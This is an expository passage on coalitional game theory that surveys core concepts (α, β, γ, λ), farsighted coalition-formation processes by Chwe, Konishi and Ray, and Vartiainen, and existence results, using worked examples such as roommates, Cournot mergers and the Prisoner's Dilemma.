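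Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, give the same information by specifying, for each x and y, which coalitions are "effective" in moving from x to y. They credit Rosenthal with stressing that cooperative game theory needs such a notion. Kimya (2020), in *Equilibrium coalitional behavior*, cites Rosenthal for the "abstract game" and points out that its players have preferences over outcomes, not over the routes that lead to them.

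The model also needs a rule for when an objection counts. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2007), which likens its set-up to Rosenthal's, requires that the coalition have the power to replace outcome x by outcome y and that each of its members strictly prefer y to x. The core is the set of outcomes to which no coalition has such an objection.

This description leaves out strategies, so it suits situations that are awkward to write as strategic games. In an example from Ali and Liu, Ann, Bella and Carol decide which two of them will share a room. Living alone is worth 1 to each. Ann gets 3 with Bella and 2 with Carol, Bella gets 3 with Carol and 2 with Ann, and Carol gets 3 with Ann and 2 with Bella. Suppose Ann and Bella share. Bella can move out alone, but Carol can do nothing alone, because she needs someone's consent to share. Bella and Carol together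 can take the room, which raises Bella's payoff from 2 to 3 and Carol's from 1 to 2. The other two pairs can be broken up in the same way, and if all three live alone, any two would rather share, so the core is empty.

Majority voting is simpler because a coalition large enough to win can move from any policy to any other, while a smaller coalition cannot change the policy. The core then consists of the policies that no winning coalition would unanimously replace.

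In *Axiomatic foundations of the core for games in effectiveness form*, Gonzalez and Lardon (2021) show that the core defined this way coincides, in suitable classes of games, with Nash equilibria, stable matchings, networks that no pair wants to change, or the Condorcet winner (the policy that beats every other in a majority vote). They also derive the core from a few axioms. One of these, Maskin monotonicity, requires a stable outcome to remain stable if preferences change without any other outcome overtaking it in anyone's ranking.

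### Strategic games in effectiveness form

To put a strategic game in this form, let the outcomes be the strategy profiles and let F_S(s) contain every profile (t_S, s_-S). A coalition's moves are then its joint deviations, an objection is a profitable joint deviation, and the core is the set of strong equilibria.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with pure strategies, the core is empty because every outcome faces an objection. One player can object to mutual cooperation by defecting, the other can then object by defecting too, and both together can object to mutual defection by returning to cooperation.

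The effectiveness form can represent Laraki's family C. Each coalition S in C has all its joint deviations available. For any other coalition, F_S(s) contains only s itself, for every s. Such a coalition can never object, because nobody strictly gains by staying at the same profile. The core therefore consists of exactly the coalitional equilibria for C.

Ali and Liu assume that a larger coalition can do everything a smaller one inside it can do, which seems to clash with this but does not change the equilibria. If only {1, 2} may deviate, {1, 2, 3} can then make that pair's moves too. But if all three players like one of those moves, players 1 and 2 do, so the pair already had that objection.

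Through the choice of F_S(s), an effectiveness relation can also express restrictions that a list of permitted coalitions cannot. For example, the weak landscape rule of Konishi, Le Breton and Weber lets two players move together only from profiles where they choose the same action, and Shinohara's feasible deviations limit both whether a coalition may move and which profiles it may move to.

This flexibility causes a problem when the modeller lets payoffs into the relation. If an intermediary passes messages between players 1 and 3 and withholds any proposal that would hurt the intermediary, one could delete the harmful moves from F_{1,3}(s). But the relation would then no longer describe only what players 1 and 3 are able to do, and it would change whenever the intermediary's payoffs changed. In *An Implementation-theoretic Approach to Non-cooperative Foundations*, Bergin and Duggan argue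 that the rules of negotiation should be strictly separate from preferences, as the rules in a constitution or a company's charter are.

### Why the outsiders matter

Much of cooperative game theory starts from a coalition function, which gives the payoffs that each coalition can secure for its members but doesn't describe what outsiders do. This omission doesn't matter in the games that the economist Martin Shubik singled out, where outsiders can hurt a coalition only by declining to join it. In other games, outsiders' actions are essential. Bergin and Duggan quote Herbert Scarf's case of an economy with undesirable goods that are costly to dispose of, where people outside a coalition can affect what its members end up with. They report that Rosenthal likewise thought the function might be inadequate because of its "restricted view of threat possibilities".

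Strategic games with larger coalitions raise the same problem, since the assumption that outsiders keep their strategies fixed fits a secret agreement better than a public alliance or merger.

### Outsiders who do their worst

The most cautious coalition would deviate only if it gained whatever the outsiders did. Game theorists distinguish two versions of this idea:

A coalition S has an α-objection to a strategy profile s if there is a joint strategy t_S such that, for every combination u_-S of the outsiders' strategies, g_i(t_S, u_-S) > g_i(s) for every i in S. S has a β-objection to s if, for every u_-S, there is a joint strategy t_S, which may depend on u_-S, that satisfies the same inequality for every i in S.

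The α-core contains the profiles to which no coalition has an α-objection, and the β-core those to which no coalition has a β-objection. An α-objection requires one plan that works against everything the outsiders might do, while a β-objection lets the coalition adapt its plan to what they do. *A Generalised λ-Core Concept* (2024) describes the β version as a sequence in which the outsiders first choose the strategies that hurt the coalition most, and the coalition then responds as well as it can. It traces the idea to Aumann's work of 1959.

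If one joint strategy makes every member of a coalition better off whatever the outsiders do, the coalition can use it as its reply to any choice they make. Every α-objection is therefore a β-objection, and the β-core lies inside the α-core. The β-core contains every strong equilibrium, because if s is a strong equilibrium and the players outside S keep to s_-S, no joint strategy makes all the members of S better off.

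The Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, but mutual cooperation is in both cores. A player who defects gets 4 if the other keeps cooperating, but the other can also defect, and then the deviator can get at most 1, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. The pair has no objection either, because no profile gives both players more than 3. Mutual defection is in neither core, because the pair can move to cooperation and there are no outsiders to interfere.

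The cores also contain less attractive profiles. A profile belongs to them if each player's expected payoff is at least 1 and the pair cannot improve on the profile. These are all the profiles in which one player cooperates for certain and the other cooperates with probability at least 1/3. In the most unequal of them, one player's expected payoff is 1 and the other's is about 3.67.

The α-core and the β-core can differ. In matching pennies with pure strategies only, the loser has no α-objection because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win, so all four profiles are in the α-core. But the loser does have a β-objection, because whatever the winner shows, the loser has a reply that wins. The β-core is therefore empty. If the players can randomize, each can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 and can hold the other to 0, and the two cores coincide.

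Bergin and Duggan design bargaining games whose outcomes match the α-core and others whose outcomes match the β-core. They conclude that the rules of the two kinds of game must differ in when a deviating coalition is punished. So the choice between α and β is partly a factual question about who can commit to a plan before the others act.

Neither version gives the vote on dividing a dollar a stable outcome, because a pair that agrees on a new division gets it whatever the third player does. The α-core is therefore empty, and the instability does not depend on assumptions about outsiders. Scarf proved in 1971 that the α-core is not empty if each player's strategy set is convex, closed and bounded, payoffs are continuous, and an average of two profiles never gives a player less than the worse of the two. The division game fails the last condition, because an average of two winning sets of proposals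 may contain no two that match.

In an α-objection, the coalition S fixes only its own strategies t_S, so the result can be any profile (t_S, u_-S), depending on what the outsiders do. To describe this, we have to specify which sets of outcomes a coalition can enforce, rather than which single outcomes it can reach, and effectivity functions do so. *On the Equivalency of Balancedness and Stability in Effectivity Function Games* (Mizutani, Lee and Nishino, 1994) gives a condition on these functions under which the core exists whatever the players' preferences.

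*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on compromise among agents in distant parts of the universe, notes that the α-core is the largest possible core, because it lets threats discourage coalitions from forming. Even so, the paper shows that a non-empty α-core can exclude the Nash bargaining solution, a compromise that looks fair. That solution needs everyone's consent and takes account of what happens if talks fail altogether, but a pair of agents may be able to do better on its own.

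The main weakness of the α-core is that it lets outsiders make threats they would not want to carry out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat is credible, because a player whose partner has defected does better by defecting too. In a market, rivals could punish a departing firm by producing so much that the price fell to zero, but they would earn nothing themselves. Few firms would expect this, and if we assume that the threat deters them all, almost any outcome counts as stable.

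### Outsiders who look after themselves

A middle course is to assume that outsiders respond in their own interest. One must then specify whether they act individually or together, and whether they choose at the same time as the coalition or after it. In the γ-core, the coalition expects a Nash equilibrium in which it acts as a single player and each outsider acts individually. In the λ-core, which *A Generalised λ-Core Concept* develops further, the coalition commits first and the outsiders then play an equilibrium among themselves.

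The example of the three Cournot firms shows how much depends on what outsiders do. The price is 1 − Q, where Q is total output, or zero if Q is above 1. Production costs nothing, and a merger of all three firms earns 1/4, which they can divide as they like. The table gives what one firm or a pair would earn by leaving the merger, and the divisions of the 1/4 that would give no firm or pair a reason to leave.

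| What the outsiders do | One firm leaves | Two firms leave | Stable divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep producing 1/6 each | 1/9 | 25/144 | None |
| Flood the market (α and β) | 0 | 0 | All |
| Respond as individuals (γ) | 1/16 | 1/9 | Each firm gets at least 1/16 |
| Respond as one block | 1/9 | 1/9 | None |
| Respond after the coalition commits (λ) | 1/12 | 1/8 | Equal shares only |

In the last row, a single firm that commits to an output q leaves its two rivals to produce (1 − q)/3 each. The price is (1 − q)/3, and the firm earns at most 1/12, at q = 1/2. The total profit to divide is 1/4, so if each of the three firms must get at least 1/12, they can only split it equally. A pair that commits first earns 1/8, which is less than the 1/6 it gets from equal shares.

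The first row has no stable division because a firm that leaves takes advantage of rivals who are still holding back their output. Dividing the same total output unequally does not help, because the profits the firms could each earn by leaving would then add up to even more than 1/3, and they have only 1/4 to share.

If the remaining firms respond individually, the full merger survives for any number of firms, provided they share profits equally. A firm that leaves a merger of n firms expects 1/(n + 1)², which is never more than its share of 1/(4n), and larger groups have no reason to leave either. The merger also survives under the λ-core, though a single firm would earn exactly its share by leaving. In Ray and Vohra's theory of binding agreements, the merger breaks up when there are five to eight firms, because the firms left behind can stay together in smaller groups. The γ-core is simpler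 to compute because it assumes that the remaining firms split up into single firms, whereas Ray and Vohra's recursion is meant to determine whether they would.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* considers games in which each payoff is a sum of separate effects of the players' actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It treats Nash equilibrium as a plausible fallback for players who make no threats, but finds that coalitions may then object to a compromise among everyone. Some large agreements are held together by the same threats that make the α-core implausible.

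### Moves that change the outsiders' position

In some settings, a coalition's move forces a change on outsiders. If Bella leaves Ann to share with Carol, Ann is left living alone. The usual convention is that a group stays together unless one of its members takes part in the move. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) studies agents who care about how everyone is grouped. In an example with an empty core, six agents start in the pairs 12, 34 and 56. Agents 3, 4, 5 and 6 regroup into 36 and 45 while 1 and 2 stay together. Agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 then form 14 and 25 while 3 and 6 stay together. The paper also gives a condition that guarantees a non-empty core. Part of this condition is that no coalition can move from one of certain top-ranked groupings to another.

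A careless effectiveness relation can also give a coalition power over outsiders who never agreed to the change. Béal and colleagues discuss a bankrupt firm that leaves 7 to four creditors with claims of 13, 9, 21 and 4. A group can count on whatever remains after the others are paid in full. Creditors 1, 2 and 3 can together count on 3, all four can count on 7, and every other group can count on nothing. In the standard model, a coalition may replace any division with another that gives its members no more in total than they can count on. Creditor 4, acting alone, may therefore replace any division with one that gives the whole 7 to creditor 3.

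This power does not affect the core, because an objection counts only if its own members gain, and creditor 4 gets nothing from the new division. It matters once players look further ahead. In the analysis by Béal and colleagues, creditor 4 gives up a payoff of 1 to make this move, expecting reactions from the others that will leave creditor 4 with at least 4. In a second paper from 2013, Ray and Vohra object that a coalition should not be able to arrange the payoffs of players outside it, a principle they call "coalitional sovereignty". They show that respecting this principle leads to very different predictions when players are farsighted.

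## Coalitions that look ahead: Konishi and Ray, and Vartiainen

The α-, γ- and λ-cores each allow the outsiders one response to a deviation. But that response may provoke another deviation, which may provoke another in turn. The original deviation benefits the group that makes it only if the group prefers the outcome where the chain ends, and predicting that outcome requires knowing which later deviations would benefit the groups that make them. Vartiainen points out that there may be no last step from which to reason backwards. Coalition-proofness and equilibrium binding agreements avoid this problem because they only let groups break into smaller ones, so every chain ends. If players can regroup, a chain may go on for ever.

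Konishi and Ray (2003), in *Coalition formation as a dynamic process*, and later Vartiainen, deal with this without a list of permissible coalitions. A coalition may make any move the effectiveness relation allows it. They add a process of coalition formation, which specifies for every outcome either which coalition moves next and to which outcome, or that play stops. Anyone who knows the process can work out where a deviation will lead. The task is then to find processes that no coalition wants to depart from.

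### Chwe's largest consistent set

Michael Chwe had tackled the problem in 1994 without such a process. An outcome y indirectly dominates an outcome x if a chain of moves leads from x to y and the members of every coalition that moves along the way prefer y to the outcome they leave. They may lose at first, as long as they gain in the end. Write u_i(x) for player i's payoff at outcome x. Chwe's definition is then:

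> A set Y of outcomes is consistent if it contains exactly those outcomes x from which every possible move by a coalition is deterred. A move by coalition S from x to z is deterred if Y contains an outcome y, either z itself or one that indirectly dominates z, with u_i(y) ≤ u_i(x) for at least one member i of S.

In other words, every move away from x might end at an outcome in Y that one of the movers likes no better than x, and this possibility deters the move. A game may have several consistent sets, but Chwe proved that one of them, the largest consistent set, contains all the others.

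The problem with the largest consistent set is that the mere possibility of a bad outcome is enough to deter a move. Dutta and Vartiainen (2020), in *Coalition formation and history dependence*, give an example with two players who start with 1 each. Player 1 can move to an outcome that pays both of them 0, and player 2 can then choose between two final outcomes with payoffs (2, 20) and (−2, 4). The largest consistent set includes the starting point because player 2 might choose (−2, 4), which is better for player 2 than 0 but leaves player 1 worse off than at the start. But player 2 would rather have 20 than 4, so player 1 can expect to get 2 and should move.

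Konishi and Ray found a different fault in the largest consistent set, which remains even when every coalition makes its best move. Three players start with payoffs of (2, 2, 2). Players 1 and 2 together, or player 3 alone, can move to (0, 0, 0). From there, player 2 alone, or players 1 and 3 together, can move to either (6, 6, 0) or (1, 0, 6), where play ends. The largest consistent set includes the start because players 1 and 2 fear ending at (1, 0, 6) and player 3 fears ending at (6, 6, 0), although only one of these outcomes can occur.

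These two fears contradict each other. Let p be the probability that play continues from (0, 0, 0) to (6, 6, 0). Players 1 and 2 gain by leaving the start if p is above 1/3, and player 3 gains by leaving if p is below 2/3. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so if the players agree on p, somebody leaves. Dutta and Vartiainen quote Chwe's description of the largest consistent set as "not so good at picking out, but ruling out with confidence".

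### Konishi and Ray's process

In Konishi and Ray's model, one outcome is in force in each period. Player i receives u_i(x) in every period in which the outcome is x, and discounts later payoffs by a factor δ_i between 0 and 1 per period. A sequence of outcomes x_0, x_1, x_2, … is therefore worth u_i(x_0) + δ_i u_i(x_1) + δ_i² u_i(x_2) + … to player i. The closer δ_i is to 1, the more patient the player. An agreement binds for one period, after which any coalition with the power to replace it may do so.

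In a strategic game, the moves are joint deviations. Players outside the deviating coalition keep their strategies for one period, as in Laraki's definition, but can respond in the next.

A process assigns to each pair of outcomes the probability p(x, y) that play moves from x to y, with p(x, x) the probability that it stays at x. These probabilities depend only on the current outcome, not on how the players reached it. Under a given process, being at x is worth

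v_i(x) = u_i(x) + δ_i × (the sum of p(x, y) v_i(y) over all outcomes y)

to player i. A move by a coalition S from x to y is profitable if v_i(y) ≥ v_i(x) for every member i, and strictly profitable if every member's value rises. It is efficient for S if S has no other move from x that all its members would value more. Then:

> A process is an equilibrium if, at every outcome x, (1) it moves to another outcome y with positive probability only if that move is profitable and efficient for some coalition, and (2) whenever some coalition has a strictly profitable move, the process leaves x with certainty, and with positive probability it makes a move that is strictly profitable and efficient for some coalition.

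The definition checks one move at a time. A coalition compares the moves it could make now, assuming that all later moves, including its own, will follow the process as before.

Foresight can change why an outcome fails. In one of Konishi and Ray's examples, three players get 2 each if they stay together. Players 1 and 2 could get 3 each as a pair, players 2 and 3 could get 4 and 1 as a pair, and anyone not in one of these groups gets 0. If players are short-sighted, the group of three breaks up because players 1 and 2 gain by leaving together. With foresight, player 1 would refuse to leave with player 2, who would then desert player 1 for player 3. The group still breaks up, because player 2 can leave alone, accept 0 for one period and then join player 3. This is worthwhile for player 2 if player 2's discount factor is at least 1/2.

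The core also rejects the group of three here, and a general result explains the agreement. Konishi and Ray consider games in which a coalition's possible payoffs do not depend on outsiders. They show that if players are patient enough, any process that never randomises and always ends at the same outcome leads to an outcome in the core. Nearly every core outcome is also the end of such a process, and the exceptions involve ties. Nearly all core outcomes therefore survive when players look far ahead, even though the core seems to assume that players look only one step ahead.

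Konishi and Ray also prove that every game with finitely many outcomes has an equilibrium process. Given any process, one can compute the values and find the strictly profitable, efficient moves from each outcome. A new process takes each of these moves with a probability that increases with the smallest gain among the movers. If there is no such move, the new process may stay put or make moves to which the movers are indifferent. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a relative of the one Nash used, guarantees that this rule leaves some process unchanged, and that process is an equilibrium.

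If all players always get the same payoff as each other and have the same discount factor, and one profile is better than all the others, every equilibrium process ends at that profile. Nash's "example of instability", in which both players get 1 or both get 0, is such a game. A test that allows only single-player deviations could not rule out its bad equilibrium, but Konishi and Ray's process does.

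### A cycle of three outcomes

The existence theorem does not say that play ever settles. Konishi and Ray show this with three players, any two of whom can share a room. The preferences follow the same pattern as those of Ann, Bella and Carol. The payoffs, with a between 0 and 1, are:

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1 | a | 0 |
| **y** | 0 | 1 | a |
| **z** | a | 0 | 1 |

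Players 2 and 3 can replace x by y, players 1 and 3 can replace y by z, and players 1 and 2 can replace z by x. Each move raises the payoffs of both players who make it, and no other moves are possible.

Suppose a process never randomises and always comes to rest, and players care only about where it rests. If it rests at x, players 1 and 2 would move there from z. A move from y to z would therefore lead to x, where player 3 gets 0 instead of a. Player 3 would not agree to that move, so play would also rest at y. But then players 2 and 3 would leave x for y, so play cannot rest at x. The same argument rules out resting at y or z.

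Konishi and Ray prove that no equilibrium process comes to rest in this game, whatever the value of a and however patient the players are. If all three players have the same discount factor δ, the equilibrium is unique. When a is at most 1/(1 + δ), the players move around the cycle, changing partners every period. Very patient players compare a with the average payoff from circling, (1 + a)/3, which exceeds a only if a is below 1/2.

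The player who now gets a is less eager to move when a is larger. Each pair breaks up with probability (1 − a)(1 − δ)/(δ(2a − 1)) per period. With a = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 this is about 0.037, so a pair lasts 27 periods on average. Pairs last longer on average when the players are more patient, but every pair eventually breaks up.

Cycles like this make sense when players collect payoffs as they go, as roommates do, but less sense when players are negotiating an agreement that takes effect once, because a negotiation that never stops produces no agreement.

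### Vartiainen's two phases

Vartiainen therefore requires the process to be deterministic and to stop after finitely many moves. Players care only about the outcome at which it stops. Vartiainen does, however, allow what happens at x to depend on the history of moves that led there.

The equilibrium condition is close to Konishi and Ray's, and it must hold after every history. If a coalition moves, the final outcome must be at least as good for each member as stopping where they are, and the coalition must have no other move that leads to a final outcome all its members strictly prefer. If the process stops, there must be no coalition with a move that leads to a final outcome all its members strictly prefer to stopping.

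To find such a process for the cycle, Vartiainen lets it be in one of two phases, q and q′:

| Outcome on the table | In phase q | In phase q′ |
|---|---|---|
| x | Play stops | Players 2 and 3 move to y |
| y | Play stops | Players 1 and 3 move to z |
| z | Play stops | Players 1 and 2 move to x |

Every move switches the phase, including a move that the process did not call for.

Suppose the current outcome is x and the phase is q, so play should stop. If players 2 and 3 move to y anyway, the phase becomes q′, so players 1 and 3 move on to z. The phase then returns to q, and play stops at z. Player 2 gets a payoff of 0 instead of a, and so would not have agreed to the first move.

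Now suppose y is on the table in phase q′. Players 1 and 3 should move to z, where they get a and 1. If they refused, play would stop at y, where they get 0 and a, so both prefer to move. The payoffs follow the same pattern at every outcome, so these two checks are enough.

Vartiainen explains in an earlier draft why two phases are enough. With one phase, the process would have to alternate between stopping and moving on at successive points of the cycle, which is impossible when the number of points is odd. Two phases turn the three points into six, so the process can alternate.

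In the roommate example, Bella stays with Ann because, if she left to live with Carol, Carol would leave her for Ann. Carol's move would be the same kind as Bella's, except that it would carry out the plan instead of departing from it, and everyone has to remember which move was the departure.

The construction does not determine which pair will share the room, because any of the three outcomes can be final, depending on the outcome and phase in which play starts.

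### What Vartiainen proves in general

For any game with finitely many outcomes, Vartiainen describes the equilibrium processes through the paths that play can follow. A collection of paths belongs to an equilibrium process when it meets three conditions. First, every outcome must have a path starting from it. Second, for every coalition that moves along a path, the path's final outcome must be at least as good as stopping at the point where that coalition moves. Third, if a coalition leaves a path, either when its turn comes or at the end, some path in the collection must lead from its new position to an outcome that does not make all its members better off. This punishment path is also in the collection, so it must meet the second and third conditions too.

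To show that such a collection always exists, we start with all the paths that meet the second condition. We then delete any path that a coalition could leave and make all its members better off, whichever of the remaining paths followed. Each deletion can remove a punishment that deterred another coalition from deviating, so we repeat the step. Vartiainen proves that at least one path from every outcome always survives. Every finite game therefore has an equilibrium process, and the surviving paths include those of every other equilibrium process.

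There are usually infinitely many paths, because a path can repeat a cycle any number of times. But repetitions do not affect where a path ends, so it is enough to examine the finitely many paths without them, and the procedure finishes in finite time. It also follows that players need only limited memory, and that the number of moves before play stops has an upper limit.

All the final outcomes lie in Chwe's largest consistent set. Konishi and Ray had already proved this for processes without memory that never randomise and always come to rest, provided that players are patient enough. Vartiainen's set can be much smaller than Chwe's. In one game with four outcomes, Chwe's set contains three of them, while Vartiainen's process always stops at the one that gives every player a payoff of 2, the highest in the game.

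Other games turn out badly for everyone. Vartiainen describes a two-person economy with starting payoffs of 4 and 1. The poorer person can rob the richer one of everything but wastes half of it, so the payoffs become 0 and 3. The two can then work together to gain 1 each, which brings the payoffs to 1 and 4. Now the first person is poorer and can rob the second, which gives 3 and 0, and working together returns them to 4 and 1.

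Every equilibrium process stops at (0, 3) or (3, 0), although the pair could reach (1, 4) or (4, 1) in one step. The person who has 3 refuses to cooperate because, after gaining 1, they would lose everything. Vartiainen shows that even if each person and the pair could move from any outcome to any other, some equilibrium processes would still stop only at these two. This is further evidence against the view, often traced to Coase, that unrestricted bargaining always leads to an efficient outcome.

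### Why cooperation wins in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with pure strategies, every process that satisfies Vartiainen's conditions stops at mutual cooperation. The argument rules out the other outcomes.

Play cannot stop where player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, with payoffs of 0 and 4. Player 1 could switch to defection, which always pays at least 1, and would then take part in a move back to cooperation only if the final payoff were at least as high. Player 1 therefore finishes with at least 1 instead of 0. The same reasoning applies to player 2 when the roles are reversed.

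Play cannot stop at mutual defection either. The pair could move to mutual cooperation, and from there play could only stay or end back at mutual defection. For it to end at mutual defection, a player would have to give up a payoff of 3 for a final payoff of 1. Play therefore ends at mutual cooperation, which both players prefer to mutual defection.

Since an equilibrium process always exists, it must stop at mutual cooperation. If one player defects, the other defects too, and the pair then returns to cooperation, so the defector gains nothing. This argument holds with or without memory.

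Coalition-proofness gives the opposite answer for the same game because it counts the defector's payoff of 4 as a real gain. In Vartiainen's model nobody receives the 4, because the outcome that yields it is only a temporary proposal. This is reasonable if the players are negotiating a contract that they will sign at the end, but less so if they are already trading with each other or polluting a lake.

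In Konishi and Ray's version, a defector gets 4 for one period and 1 in the next, when the other player defects too, and then the pair returns to cooperation. Over the first two periods a defector gets 4 + δ and a cooperator gets 3 + 3δ, so cooperation lasts if δ is at least 1/2. If the payoff from defecting alone were more than 5, no amount of patience would sustain cooperation. One equilibrium process would then cycle forever through cooperation, defection by one player and mutual defection. Chwe's set contains only mutual cooperation, however large the payoff from defecting alone.

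Even with the original payoffs and patient players, Konishi and Ray's model does not guarantee steady cooperation. It also has a random equilibrium process in which cooperation occasionally breaks down and then recovers. But no equilibrium process with patient players stays at mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium.

### Memory as a way to deter

Dutta and Vartiainen also use memory, but in a framework that Dutta and Vohra developed in 2017. All players share one expectation about which coalition will move next after any history. Every coalition that moves must strictly gain in the end and have no better move. Dutta and Vartiainen prove that such an expectation exists for every finite game, and that the final outcomes again lie within Chwe's largest consistent set.

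In one of their examples, players can sustain an outcome that is good for everybody if they remember past moves. Three players have 3 each. Any two can break the arrangement, which leaves everyone with 0, and any two can then take 4 each and leave the third with 0. If behaviour depends only on the current outcome, the players expect a particular pair to move from (0, 0, 0). That pair can gain by breaking the original arrangement, so the arrangement fails. With memory, the pair that moves next can depend on who broke the arrangement. If players 1 and 2 broke it, players 2 and 3 then take 4 each, so player 1 would not join in breaking it.

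Another example combines the approach with a list of permissible coalitions. Three countries each choose clean or dirty industry. A dirty country gains 1, and every country loses half the square of the number of other dirty countries. If all are clean, each gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for all to be dirty, which gives each −1. Countries may move alone or in the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3}, but not as the pair {1, 3} or all three together.

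Suppose that all are clean and country 1 turns dirty. Country 3 follows, then country 2. Countries 1 and 2 now clean up together, which leaves country 3 as the only polluter and country 1 with −1/2. If country 2 had turned dirty first, countries 2 and 3 would have cleaned up instead. All three countries are dirty just before the clean-up in both cases, so the players must remember who turned dirty first to know who should clean up. These punishments also require two countries to act together, so they would be impossible if the family contained only single players.

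### Does memory admit too much?

Konishi and Ray had left open how much their model would still rule out if behaviour could depend on history. For the cycle of three outcomes, it rules out nothing. Memory also makes (2, 2, 2), the outcome with which Konishi and Ray had criticised Chwe, stable again. Players 1 and 2 are deterred from leaving it because play can then go on to (1, 0, 6), and player 3 is deterred because play can then go on to (6, 6, 0). These two expectations no longer contradict each other, because they concern different histories.

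The vote on dividing a dollar is more worrying. Suppose that any pair can bind itself to take the dollar. Dutta and Vartiainen prove that a solution exists for a broad class of games that includes this one. Their result holds even under a stronger test, which requires that no coalition sharing a member with the coalition due to move has a better move of its own.

The solution they construct contains every division of the whole total that gives something to each essential player, one without whom the others would get less. Nobody is essential here, because any two players can take the dollar without the third, so every division of the whole dollar is stable. Equal shares, for example, are stable because if players 1 and 2 took half each, player 3 could offer player 1 sixty cents and leave player 2 with nothing. Nash equilibrium allows the same divisions, although here every coalition is free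 to move.

People remember who broke an agreement, so a modeler needs a reason to forbid them from acting on it. Allowing memory does not make every outcome stable, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. But when punishments can depend on history, predicting what players will do requires knowing which punishments they expect, and the theory only identifies which expectations would be self-consistent. Its results are a safer guide to which agreements could last than to which agreement people will reach.

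It is itself a strong assumption that everyone shares the same expectation about how play will continue. Bloch and van den Nouweland, whom Dutta and Vartiainen cite, let individuals' expectations differ.

### Who moves, and one move at a time

In both models, the equilibrium process, rather than the rules of the game, determines which coalition moves. When several coalitions want to move, a process that never randomises selects only one. Ray and Vohra instead add an explicit protocol that gives the probability that each coalition becomes active, which may depend on the history of play. They argue that this helps with coordination failures.

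Konishi and Ray give an example of such a failure. Two players get 1 each at a good outcome and 0 each at a bad one. Moving from the good outcome to the bad one takes one period, in which the player who switches first gets −1 and the other gets −5. Suppose each expects that one of them will switch next period, and that either is equally likely to do so. Waiting is worth 1 − 3δ and switching at once is worth −1, so if δ is at least 2/3, both want to switch first. The players leave the good outcome and stay at the bad one only because each fears that the other will switch first.

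Vartiainen acknowledges that one can criticize the assumption that only one coalition is active at a time, and discusses an example from Xue. Player 1 starts with 6 and player 2 with 0. Player 1 can move to an outcome with payoffs (7, 4), from which player 2 alone can move to (5, 10) and the two together can move to (10, 5). Vartiainen's process allows play to end at (10, 5), since the pair gains by moving there and only the pair is active. But player 2 would do better to move alone to (5, 10). Vartiainen shows that one can also test every smaller group within the active coalition without losing the existence result.

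Letting every coalition object at any point can instead rule out too much. In another of Xue's examples, two players start with nothing. Player 1 can move to (2, 1) and player 2 can move to (1, 2). Each would rather move than let the other move, so each path faces an objection, and Xue's solution is empty. Vartiainen's solution accepts both paths, which seems right, because one of the two will surely move.

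The restriction to one change at a time also matters for coalitions. A single player with a fixed discount factor who can gain by changing a plan can also gain by changing just one step of it. Konishi and Ray show that this fails for coalitions, because every member has to gain at each step. Their example has the same shape as the economy with robbery. Its four payoffs, in order round the circle, are (2, 0), (6, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 6), and play can rest at (2, 0) and (0, 2). If the pair leaves only one of these, play stops at the other, and one player loses. If the pair agreed to leave both, play would circle for ever and give patient players about 2.25 each on average, more than either gets at either resting point.

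Kimya removes this restriction. A coalition may change its plan at any number of points at once, as long as all its members prefer the new course of play at every point where the plan changes. The pair in Konishi and Ray's example can therefore leave both resting points. Kimya's approach needs no protocol. In finite games where play can never return to an earlier point, one can find the equilibria by working backwards from the end. When only single players move in such games, the result is subgame perfect equilibrium, the standard solution for games played in sequence.

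However, an equilibrium may not exist. Dutta and Vartiainen note that the cycle of three outcomes has none, because Kimya's plans depend only on the current position. Kimya's second concept, credible equilibrium coalitional behavior, exists for every finite game. Under it, a deviation doesn't count if further deviations could follow that leave one of the original deviators worse off. Kimya defines it by applying Chwe's method to whole plans instead of outcomes, so the possibility of a bad result is again enough to deter a coalition.

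The analyst's choice of who moves next therefore plays much the same role as Laraki's list of permissible coalitions, and it needs the same kind of evidence. Some institutions provide that evidence, such as a legislature whose rules determine who makes the next proposal. In informal talks, where anyone can approach anyone, an analyst who cannot say which coalitions will form is unlikely to know which will move first.

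## When an equilibrium exists: Laraki's theorem and its condition

Konishi and Ray's model and Vartiainen's both guarantee an equilibrium process for every game with finitely many outcomes. Laraki's definition does not guarantee an equilibrium, since the Prisoner's Dilemma has none when the players may deviate alone or together. Whether an equilibrium exists for a given list of permissible coalitions depends on the payoffs, and Laraki gives a condition under which one does. The condition is meant to cover both Nash's case and Aumann's, which earlier theorems treated separately.

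### The two older theorems

Nash's proof covers games with finitely many pure strategies. A game in which firms can choose any output needs a more general result, and *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives the standard one, which it credits to papers by Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg, all from 1952. A Nash equilibrium exists if every strategy set is compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary cases) and convex (containing every weighted average of its members), payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in that player's own strategy. Quasi-concavity means that, whatever the others do, a weighted average of two strategies is never worse for the player than the worse of the two. The proof uses a fixed-point argument like Nash's.

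For strong equilibrium, the older condition is balancedness, which comes from cooperative game theory. A family of coalitions is balanced if the coalitions can be given weights such that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to one. For example, the three pairs among three players form a balanced family, with a weight of one half each. A cooperative game is balanced if all the players together can achieve any list of payoffs, one per player, that every coalition in some balanced family can achieve for its members. Dividing a dollar among three players by majority vote is not balanced, because each pair can give its members 50 cents each, but giving all three players 50 cents would take $1.50.

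Ichiishi extended the idea to games in which outsiders affect a coalition, as Urai, Shiozawa, Murakami and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Generalization of the Social Coalitional Equilibrium Structure*. His condition is that, for every profile s, the cooperative game defined by what each coalition could get by deviating from s is balanced. The proof uses the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz–Shapley theorem. If closed sets, one for each coalition, cover a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions) in a suitable way, the theorem guarantees that the sets belonging to some balanced family of coalitions have a point in common. This gives, for each s, a list of payoffs that the players can reach together and that no coalition can improve on while outsiders keep to s. A second fixed-point argument finds a profile s that itself delivers the payoffs on its list.

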